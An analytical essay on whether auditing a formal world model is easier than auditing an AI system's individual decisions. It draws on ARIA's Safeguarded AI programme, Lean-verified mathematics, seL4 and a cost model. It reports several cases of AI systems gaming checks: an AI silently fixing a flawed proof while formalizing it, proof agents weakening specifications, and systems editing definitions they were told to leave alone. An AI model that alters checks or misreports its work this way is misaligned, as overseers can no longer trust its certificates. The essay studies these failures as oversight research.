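# Whether auditing a formal world model is easier than auditing an AI system's judgment

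## Two things one could audit: the model or the decisions

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only after a mathematical check has shown that its output is acceptable. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The check uses a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, because it cannot be run on the world itself. A safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable.

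People can check whether to trust an AI system in two ways. They can read and test its world model and specification, which is a model audit, or they can judge all or a sample of its individual outputs, which is a decision audit. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope that the model audit is easier, while critics suspect that it involves the same work in different notation.

### A gate in front of a power grid

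Suppose an AI system proposes an hourly schedule for a regional power grid, setting which generators run, at what output, and which batteries charge or discharge. The world model describes the limits of the transmission lines, how demand can vary, and how equipment fails. The specification might cap the probability of an overload on any given day at one in ten thousand.

The example and its number are invented, but people do want to do this. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists real-time power dispatch among its candidate applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project that aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain with many cooperating learned controllers. According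 to the university, grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees.

At 5 pm in the invented grid, the AI system proposes a schedule. A verifier, the procedure that checks outputs, tries to show that the schedule meets the specification under every demand pattern and equipment failure the model allows. The schedule takes effect only if the verifier produces a certificate, which is checkable evidence such as a proof or a probability bound. If the verifier fails, the AI system can try another schedule, but a grid can't stop in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. They also suggest a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that observations still agree with the model and triggers the backup if they don't.

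People have to trust the model, the specification and the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. They don't have to understand how the AI system arrived at the schedule or follow the proof themselves, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the program can do the checking.

In the paper's formal definition, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system will observe. It returns a set because sometimes nobody knows the right probabilities, and the verifier must then account for all the candidates. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions) in a given model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if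 the result falls in a permitted range. For the grid, the number is the daily probability of an overload, and the permitted range is 0 to 0.0001. With hourly schedules, one simple way to stay within that range is to require each certificate to bound its own hour's risk at one in 240,000. The risk over 24 hours is then at most one in ten thousand, whether or not the hours are independent.

All of this holds relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 24 hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 97.6%. This leaves up to a 2.4% chance each day that the certificate doesn't apply, more than two hundred times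 the risk the specification was supposed to allow. Reducing the risk from model error to one in ten thousand per day would require an ε of about four in a million per hour. The verifier cannot establish ε, so someone has to judge how far to trust the model.

### Six levels of world model

How much there is to judge depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank six approaches by how much safety each would give if it worked:

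- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the AI system's code.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which state how each variable depends, with some randomness, on its causes. People test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, for instance in the scientific literature.
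- **Level 3:** The world model is again one or more probabilistic causal models, and machine learning may have helped to write them, but now they have been "fully audited by human domain experts".
- **Level 4:** A formal proof shows that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** There is again no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

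Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, both do without a model. At Level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down, and at Level 5 the proof doesn't need any. Level 5 is attainable for some modest properties, such as "the schedule never sets a generator above its rated output", which depends only on the schedule. A specification about outcomes, such as "no line overloads", generally needs a model because it also depends on what customers do at 5 pm.

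Auditing matters most at Level 3. A proof ties a Level 4 model to physics, whereas a Level 3 model relies on experts who have read it and believe it. The definition does not specify how many experts are needed, what they should check beyond the equations, or when they may stop. The level also doesn't depend on who wrote the model. If an AI system writes one as a probabilistic program, Dalrymple and colleagues would put it at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how extensively people audit it. The same code can therefore move up a level because experts have gone through it. This makes the classification depend heavily on the word "fully", which is especially worrying if AI-written models and specifications contain errors that are hard to spot.

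One could try using Level 4, but only for parts of the problem. The paper allows mixed levels within a single system, with strict models for the engineering and weaker ones for anything social. The physics of power lines is well understood, but demand for electricity depends on people, and according to the paper, a model of human behavior is unlikely to be both readable and highly accurate. Even a perfect model of the physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on the current state of the grid, such as whether a transformer is about to fail.

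For the human part of the model, the paper proposes nondeterminism. The model gives a set of possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. The grid model might allow any demand within 20% of the forecast. If real demand never leaves that band, this part of the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows every behavior the real system can show, and usually more. This makes the auditor's job easier, because she only has to judge whether 20% is wide enough and doesn't need a theory of why households turn on their ovens. But a wider band makes the verifier reject more schedules that would have been fine.

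### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build this architecture and show it working. Its first director was David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors. His 2024 thesis called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" and aimed at world models on Levels 2 to 4. Dalrymple stated that teams of humans had to audit the models because they had to serve as the "root of trust" for certification. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, and grid balancing was the first example listed. The larger hope was that success would persuade other countries and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

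Most of that plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the strand meant to develop specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper. Frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund now looked likely to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have picked none of the applicants.

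ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the planned second funding phase for cyber-physical applications would not go ahead and that the focus would move to cybersecurity. It explained that the programme had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface, but that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Existing application projects would run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

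In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modeling and verification. The new goal is for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software and other artifacts very quickly, to make society more resilient.

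The gatekeeper is no longer central, but the need for a model audit has, if anything, grown. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever has to be right for a guarantee to mean anything. When proofs become easy to produce and machines check them, the remaining doubt is about the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read. The thesis includes plans for tools to help them by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Specifications also reflect choices about acceptable risk, according to the thesis. In the grid example, engineering can't determine whether one overload day in ten thousand is tolerable, and the people who would lose power have a claim to be consulted.

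As of October 2026, the programme is still recruiting for its new direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, opened the cybersecurity work. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a budget of £20 million, with three to six teams each receiving about £2.5–3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives 31 October as the next deadline. According to the newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a central red team will attack each verified system, and ARIA will name the first-round winners "in the coming months".

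There are no results yet, and when they come they may not settle much about grids. In Dalrymple and colleagues' software examples, the world model can be quite simple. For translating code between languages, it consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. Auditing that is a different task from auditing a description of demand and equipment failure across a region. Energy dispatch is still in version 2.0 as one of many possible applications, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

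### What the model audit is supposed to win

The case for auditing the model makes two claims: that it costs less than auditing decisions, and that it catches more.

The example grid produces 8,760 schedules a year, and somebody who wants to audit every decision has to judge each one. The model needs one audit, and another whenever it changes, so the work is spread (amortized) over all the schedules that rely on it. Dalrymple and colleagues make a slightly different version of this argument. They compare their approach with suites of safety tests, which developers would presumably have to redo for every new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods carry over. They also suggest that a readable world model may be easier to create than a readable policy, as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing it well. They don't claim that this holds in general, and call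 it an empirical question for each domain.

Dalrymple objects that ordinary testing covers a finite set of questions, so a clean result gives very little confidence about anything outside that set. A verifier covers every condition the model allows. On the grid, that would include two lines failing during a cold snap, even if no test sample has ever included such an evening. This is a real advantage of verification, but the people auditing the model have the separate task of finding what is wrong with it, and the verifier's thoroughness doesn't help them catch more errors.

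The counterclaim starts from that gap. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects" that are relevant to the specification. No certificate can show that it does, since every certificate takes the model as given. An expert has to decide, using much the same knowledge of lines, weather and customers that she would need to judge a schedule. Judging the model is arguably harder, because it has to be right about every evening and a schedule covers only one. Being able to read the model doesn't remove the difficulty. According to a footnote in Dalrymple, even a fully transparent model can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways".

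Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They reply that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems correct, and it means that decision audits rest on assumptions too. But explicit assumptions give the model audit an advantage only if readers notice the false ones, and whether they do is an empirical question. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but a model can be accurate without any human being able to audit it.

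Auditing the model could take less work than reviewing individual decisions and still miss errors that such a review would catch. Suppose the grid's model has no variable for planned maintenance. This is an omission, meaning a missing variable or mechanism that affects safety in the world. An operator who reviews tonight's schedule may remember that a crew has taken a line out of service. But the verifier will pass the schedule, tonight and every other night a crew is at work, unless someone noticed the missing variable during the audit or a runtime monitor detects the discrepancy.

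## Why rules may be simpler to check than the choices made under them

Auditing a model instead of decisions makes most sense if the model is easier to understand, as the rules of chess are easier to understand than skilled play. Dalrymple and colleagues give this example and another from geometry, where writing down Euclid's axioms is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

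The comparison is part of a discussion of another route to guarantees, in which researchers would try to extract a readable policy from an opaque AI system and prove things about that policy directly, instead of building a world model. The two examples suggest that this would be harder, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow that it may be easier where a good enough world model is out of reach. Which approach is easier therefore remains an empirical question for each domain.

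A decision audit doesn't need a readable policy, though. The reviewer looks at one move at a time, and a single move is even shorter than the rules, but its consequences make it hard to judge. Whether a knight sacrifice works can depend on variations ten moves deep, and the reviewer has to search through them or trust her feel for the position. The rules determine all of those variations without listing them, so a computer that has the rules can do the searching. This is the version of the argument that matters for guaranteed safe AI, where people read a short set of rules and the verifier works out its very long consequences.

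### Finding a proof and checking one

The other asymmetry is between finding a certificate and checking it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the numbers came from a mathematician, an untrustworthy AI system or a lucky guess.

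The clearest large-scale case is AI-written mathematics in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. If the kernel accepts it, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof. She still has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions behind it and the axioms it relies on. She also has to make sure that nobody used the keyword "sorry", which lets a step through without proof, but Lean flags that automatically.

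Auditors have a similar task in guaranteed safe AI. The theorem's statement corresponds to the claim that an output meets the specification, and the definitions and axioms correspond to the world model.

The definitions can be misleading. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone writes the example grid's specification as "capacity minus load is at least zero" and stores both quantities as natural numbers. Every schedule then meets the specification, including one that loads a line to twice its rating, and the verifier will certify them all. The proofs would be valid, so only someone reading the definitions could catch the mistake, and how reliably people do that is a separate question.

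Somebody also has to put the proof into checkable form first. OpenAI said that an unreleased AI system needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Formalizing a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, took longer. The company's announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September 2026 and the end of its formalization to 16 October. But machines did that work, and the asymmetry is meant to save human effort.

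### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with a Lean certificate for each. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most followed a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

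This time only some results had been formalized in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a formalization at about 42%, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November. For theoretical computer science and combinatorics, *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a badge on every family with a Lean formalization.

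One formalized result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. A day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people were "pretty sure" it was a proof, and pointed to the Lean certificate. As far as he could tell, humans had understood almost none of the released proofs. Proof checking is supposed to let people be confident in a proof they don't understand.

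The unformalized papers, which were the majority, had more problems. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It is unclear who caught the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while *Scientific American*, as relayed by Infobae, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries that the unformalized ones may contain serious errors.

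For these papers, mathematicians are back to judging one argument after another, which is something like a decision audit. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician called even the list of abstracts overwhelming, and a third had a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Experts were struggling with the volume before they had properly started on the proofs.

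### What a Lean certificate leaves open

A paper can be published with a valid Lean certificate and still contain an unsound argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a deliberately bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but their proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The AI system had repaired the argument without saying so, so the successful check was no evidence that the original was sound.

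Bastounis and colleagues then found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI replied that its AI systems may have produced two distinct proofs.

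In guaranteed safe AI, if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the guarantee holds even if the prose explanation is wrong. However, auditors may read the prose instead of the formal statement because it is easier. An AI system could supply an easy-to-read English description of a grid model that differs in one term from the equations the verifier uses.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The result concerns arbitrary texts, so a careful person can still compare one formula with one sentence. But no fully automatic check of faithfulness can work in every case, whereas checking a finished formal proof is a routine computation.

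The Yang–Mills proof is the clearest example so far of people auditing a statement and leaving the proof to the machine. OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The formalization is about a million lines long. There is also a 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said "we do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

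Woit objected almost immediately in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless further properties come with it, and he argues that the weak form is all OpenAI proved. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole enterprise, and the committee had strong credentials. One of its members, Jaffe, co-wrote the official description. But Woit's objection concerns what the theorem amounts to, which the kernel can't settle, and not any step of the million lines. So checking the statement took expert judgment, and experts still disagreed, even though this problem, unlike a power grid, already had a carefully written official description.

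### Rules that someone has to discover

Mathematics is also an easy case because a theorem doesn't have to match anything outside mathematics. A proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is about the equations, and doesn't show that water in a pipe can reach infinite speed. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof because the theory's predictions agree very closely with measurements.

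The rules of chess can't be wrong about chess, because people stipulated them and they are complete. Euclid's axioms are also stipulated as mathematics, but as a description of physical space they are a hypothesis, and a slightly false one. A surveyor can ignore the error, but engineers working on satellite navigation have to correct for relativity. The axioms are equally short and readable in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from their readability whether the error matters.

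People have to discover the dynamics of a grid, a market or a human body. The analogy with chess works best for a domain that is closed, engineered and well measured. In a closed domain, people know or control everything that can affect the outcome. In an engineered domain, the parts follow a design that someone can consult. In a well-measured domain, anyone can compare the model with what happens, including under the unusual conditions where safety is at stake.

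Translating a program from C to Rust, an application that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, does well on all three. The program responds only to its inputs, people designed both languages, and engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs as often as they like. The translator may be an AI system with billions of parameters that nobody can read, so the model is much simpler than the policy. Even this domain isn't perfectly closed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a model of the software alone would leave out.

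In medical diagnosis, another application on their list, the policy can be easier to audit than the world model, the reverse of chess. The world model is supposed to describe the human body, with "the complexities and nuances of human physiology and pathology", as well as environmental factors that contribute to disease. Nobody designed the body, patients are constantly exposed to foods and infections that the model doesn't include, and doctors can't measure much of what matters without surgery. A policy can be as short as "Give this antibiotic for that infection", and a randomized trial can establish that it works without anybody modeling the patient's biochemistry.

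Good engineering alone doesn't guarantee that a world model will be simpler than the policy used in that world, the way the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well. A thermostat's policy takes one line (heat the house when it is below 19 degrees), while a model of how heat moves through the house could take pages. The argument holds only for tasks that are hard to do well in a world that is easy to describe.

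Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as cases where engineers have built adequate models by hand, because the operating environment is known or controllable. They concede that this may not be possible for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and propose having machines learn or write the model instead. That may improve accuracy, but it weakens the appeal to chess, because nothing ensures that a machine-made model of an economy will be short enough for anyone to read.

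### Covering only what the specification needs

Supporters reasonably reply that a safety model doesn't have to describe the whole domain. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the AI system. It can leave out most properties of the world and be imprecise about the rest. Engineers already work this way when they show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modeling the climate. Cryptographers can likewise prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will write.

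How much work this saves depends on the specification, as two proposals about DNA synthesis in the same paper illustrate. One is a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the model has to cover little more than the machine itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the tasks that need no complex modeling. The other is an AI system that screens sequences for anything that could harm human health. Its world model has to capture how molecular structure relates to disease, which is a large part of biology. The list is much easier to audit, but a biologist has to decide what goes on it, and a dangerous sequence that nobody listed will pass with a valid proof.

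Indirect causes are also a problem for the reply. The grid's specification mentions only overloads, but the current in the lines at 5 pm depends on demand, which depends on the weather, on prices and on whether a football final has gone to extra time. The modeler can keep the model short by leaving these out and putting a band around demand, as in the earlier 20% example. But to judge whether the band is wide enough, the auditor has to know quite a lot about all three.

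## Spreading the cost of one audit over many certified outputs

An auditor's work is expensive if she has to learn about weather, prices and football before she can approve a band around demand. The economic argument for the model audit is that she only has to do this work once. In their comparison with safety tests, Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers are tempted to skip expensive safety measures, and that this temptation should shrink if they can check new AI systems "at a much lower marginal cost".

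The claim that costs can be spread over many outputs is limited to "some approaches" and covers only the specifications and the methods, which developers pay for once. It doesn't cover the world model, although that is the part most likely to go out of date.

One audit of a world model can support many outputs, since the same model is used to check tonight's schedule and tomorrow's. The grid operator can also keep the audited model when it replaces the AI scheduler, because the gate checks the schedule regardless of which system produced it. Audits of an AI system's decisions carry over less well, since a clean record for the old system is weak evidence about the new one.

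Reuse across AI systems is the less reliable of the two. A new AI system may take actions that the model doesn't cover, such as setting prices for car charging. It may also be better at optimizing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once something optimizes for the proxy (Goodhart's law), so a specification may have to be very accurate when the AI system plans well. The model presumably has to be as well. If the model wrongly allows one pattern of line loads, a strong scheduler looking for the cheapest certified schedule could produce that pattern every night, even if a weaker one might never have found it.

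### When the model audit breaks even

How many outputs does it take before auditing the model is cheaper than reviewing decisions? Measure everything in hours of expert work, with computing costs converted into hours:

- *C* is the cost of the model audit.
- *d* is the cost of reviewing one decision.
- *s* is the share of decisions that people would otherwise review.
- *v* is the cost of verifying one output.
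- *u* is the cost of upkeep per output.
- *o* is the share of outputs outside the model's scope, which somebody still has to review by hand.

For *N* outputs, reviewing decisions costs *s·d·N*. With a model, the operator pays *C* at the start and then *v + u + o·d* for each output. The two totals are equal when

*N = C / (s·d − v − u − o·d)*

The denominator is the saving on each output. If it is zero or negative, no number of outputs is enough.

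The following figures for the grid are invented. Auditing the model takes 4,000 hours, or just over two years' full-time work for one person. Judging one schedule takes half an hour, verifying it takes the equivalent of 0.01 hours, and upkeep comes to 0.16 hours. A fifth of schedules fall outside the model's scope, perhaps because of a storm it doesn't cover.

If people would otherwise review every schedule, the audit saves 0.5 − 0.01 − 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.23 hours per schedule and breaks even after about 17,400 schedules, which takes two years at one schedule an hour. If they would otherwise review only 5%, the operator spends an extra 0.27 − 0.025 = 0.245 hours per schedule, on top of the original 4,000 hours, so time savings alone never justify the audit.

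| Invented case | Hours saved per schedule | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People would review everything | 0.23 | 17,400 schedules (2 years) |
| Same, with half the upkeep | 0.31 | 12,900 schedules (1.5 years) |
| Same as the first, with half of schedules out of scope | 0.08 | 50,000 schedules (5.7 years) |
| Same as the first, with a schedule every five minutes and the same yearly upkeep | 0.38 | 10,600 schedules (5 weeks) |
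| People would review 60% | 0.03 | 133,000 schedules (15 years) |
| People would review 5% | −0.245 | never |

With these figures, the model audit can break even only if people would otherwise review more than 54% of schedules. Upkeep accounts for 32 of those percentage points, out-of-scope schedules for 20 and verification for 2. Making verification free would lower the break-even point only from 17,400 schedules to 16,700.

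The 5% case compares a small sample with a full review of everything out of scope, but each schedule would still lose 0.15 hours if the operator sampled only 5% of the out-of-scope schedules too. Sampling takes less time because it lets 95% of schedules through unreviewed, and the sample supports only limited statistical inferences about them. An operator who accepts that has no financial reason to audit a model, and would need to believe that the model audit catches more.

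The five-minute case shows that amortization can still help a great deal. Upkeep depends mostly on how often the grid changes, so the 0.16 hours per schedule is better understood as about 1,400 hours a year. Spread over twelve times as many schedules, that comes to about 0.013 hours each. This advantage assumes that judging a five-minute schedule would still take half an hour. Several grids similar enough to share one model would get a similar benefit.

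### What seL4 cost

The best records of effort for this kind of work come from software, particularly seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the correctness proof took 20.5, about nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team expected a second kernel to take six person-years of proof and eight in total, about twice the standard estimate for building a kernel with no assurance.

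seL4 cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimated that doing it again would cost $127 per line. The seL4 team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) notes that an earlier unverified kernel from a similar university setting still cost a third to half as much.

The proof was also reusable. Because the team had proved that the C code follows a simpler specification, they could prove further properties about the specification alone. Integrity, which limits what memory a program can change, took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they estimated for a direct proof about the code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, against an estimate of at least 20 person-years. But 18.5 of those person-months went into making the specification deterministic and repairing the older proofs. New questions can require changes to the model.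 A grid operator who later wanted guarantees about voltage, for example, might find that the model has no variable for it.

Local, low-level changes to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, roughly in proportion to their size. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a simple new system call took about a week. But the effort also depended on how much of the proof a change affected. When the team added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, the change touched less than 5% of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. At the same ratio, a fundamental change to the invented grid model would take 680 hours, so the yearly upkeep hours would cover about two such changes. The analogy is loose, since seL4's figure is for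 proving and the grid's is for auditing. Kernel developers can also reject an awkward feature, while the grid model has to account for changes its developers don't control, such as households buying heat pumps.

The proofs are very long. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) puts the seL4 kernel's proof at roughly 200,000 lines, which people have maintained and extended as the kernel evolved. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites an empirical study suggesting that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

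Most of this effort went into the proof and doesn't belong in *C*. The abstract specification took only about four person-months to write. In an earlier paper on the kernel, Klein et al. (2009) concede that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and easier to reason about. That is encouraging for the model audit, since there is less to read.

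However, the proof work also served as an audit of the specification. Its first stage led to some 500 changes in seL4's two specifications, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. People found these problems through years of trying to write proofs, so someone who only read the specification would have had to find them another way.

### What AI agents have made cheaper

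AI agents can now do most of the proving. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. Even if both researchers worked on it full-time, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. For example, the xv6 proof covers the hardware in much more detail but doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another.

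Maintaining the proofs also took less work. Any edit to xv6 changes the compiled program that the proofs are about, and after each edit an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

The finished development has about 1.6 million lines, but as with Lean proofs, people only have to check what the main theorem says. Kaashoek and Zeldovich counted about 4,600 lines of definitions behind it, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the RISC-V processor. The part people have to audit is therefore less than 2% of the development, but nearly four times as long as the kernel. A tool translated the processor description from another language, which may have made it longer.

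RISC-V International, the body behind the processor standard, has adopted the processor description, and anyone who verifies software for these chips can build on it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found an error in it when part of their proof failed. The description allowed one processor core to bring back a memory mapping that another had just deleted. They submitted a fix, and the maintainers agreed that the problem was real. An error in a shared model affects everyone who relies on it, but they all benefit when someone corrects it.

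Getting the statements right took much more human effort than the proofs did. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project, and in three cases the researchers needed three attempts to state the goal precisely enough. Early on, agents often changed a function's specification to make its proof easier.

At one point the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous. It assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk, so it didn't cover what a crash might have done to the old one. The project's notes recorded this, but they were long and full of low-level details, and the researchers hadn't read all of them. The researchers discovered the problem when they asked an agent to confirm that everything was finished.

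Other teams that build verified software with AI agents report much the same. Generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, but according to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), it hasn't by itself made them easier to trust. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software, found that the bottleneck moved to writing correct specifications and reviewing them against the relevant standards. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents built verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, concludes that specifications are "where human attention now belongs".

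AI systems can also write the specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of about 62 cents to generate specifications and verify a program against them, and contrasts this with five calendar months of manual work on one real-world parser. The programs aren't comparable, and someone still has to read a generated specification before relying on it.

Agents reduce *v* and the part of *u* that comes from repairing proofs. By themselves, they don't reduce *C* or the work of reviewing out-of-scope outputs by hand and re-auditing the model when it changes. *C* may rise if AI systems write longer models.

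### When people have to audit again

If an agent repairs a proof and leaves the definitions alone, nobody has to repeat the audit. But agents sometimes change the definitions too. In *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were asked to repair failed proofs in Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4. Isabelle accepted 144 of the final candidates, but in six of those the AI system had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. All six came from setups in which it could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the proof, it made no forbidden changes and produced 29 valid repairs in 36 attempts, compared with 31 for the equivalent whole-file setup. Losing two repairs seems minor if nobody has to reread the definitions after every repair.

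Without such limits, small changes can add up. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a double-tank project in which a series of edits changed definitions, assumptions, boundary conventions and public claims. Isabelle accepted every edit, and the resulting theory was valid but no longer quite matched the original task. A program can detect changes to protected text, but according to the study, a developer still has to judge whether the model is adequate.

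Locking the definitions doesn't help when the world changes. If the operator connects a large battery, somebody has to update the grid model and work out which old assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed term, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. Rerunning the verifier takes little work, but it will repeat the same mistakes if nobody has updated the model. A full model audit every year would catch more, but in the invented grid it would take 0.46 hours per schedule. Adding verification and out-of-scope reviews brings that to 0.57 hours, which is more than judging every schedule would take. The approach therefore saves time only if people can re-audit just what has changed, which may be hard because a small change can have far-reaching effects, as reply capabilities show.

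### One error behind every certificate

Relying on one audit for many outputs also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose each of the grid's 8,760 schedules in a year has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The operator should expect about 88 bad schedules, and the number will almost always be between 60 and 115. Suppose instead that the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every schedule bad. The expected number is still about 88, but there is a 99% chance of no bad schedules and a 1% chance of 8,760.

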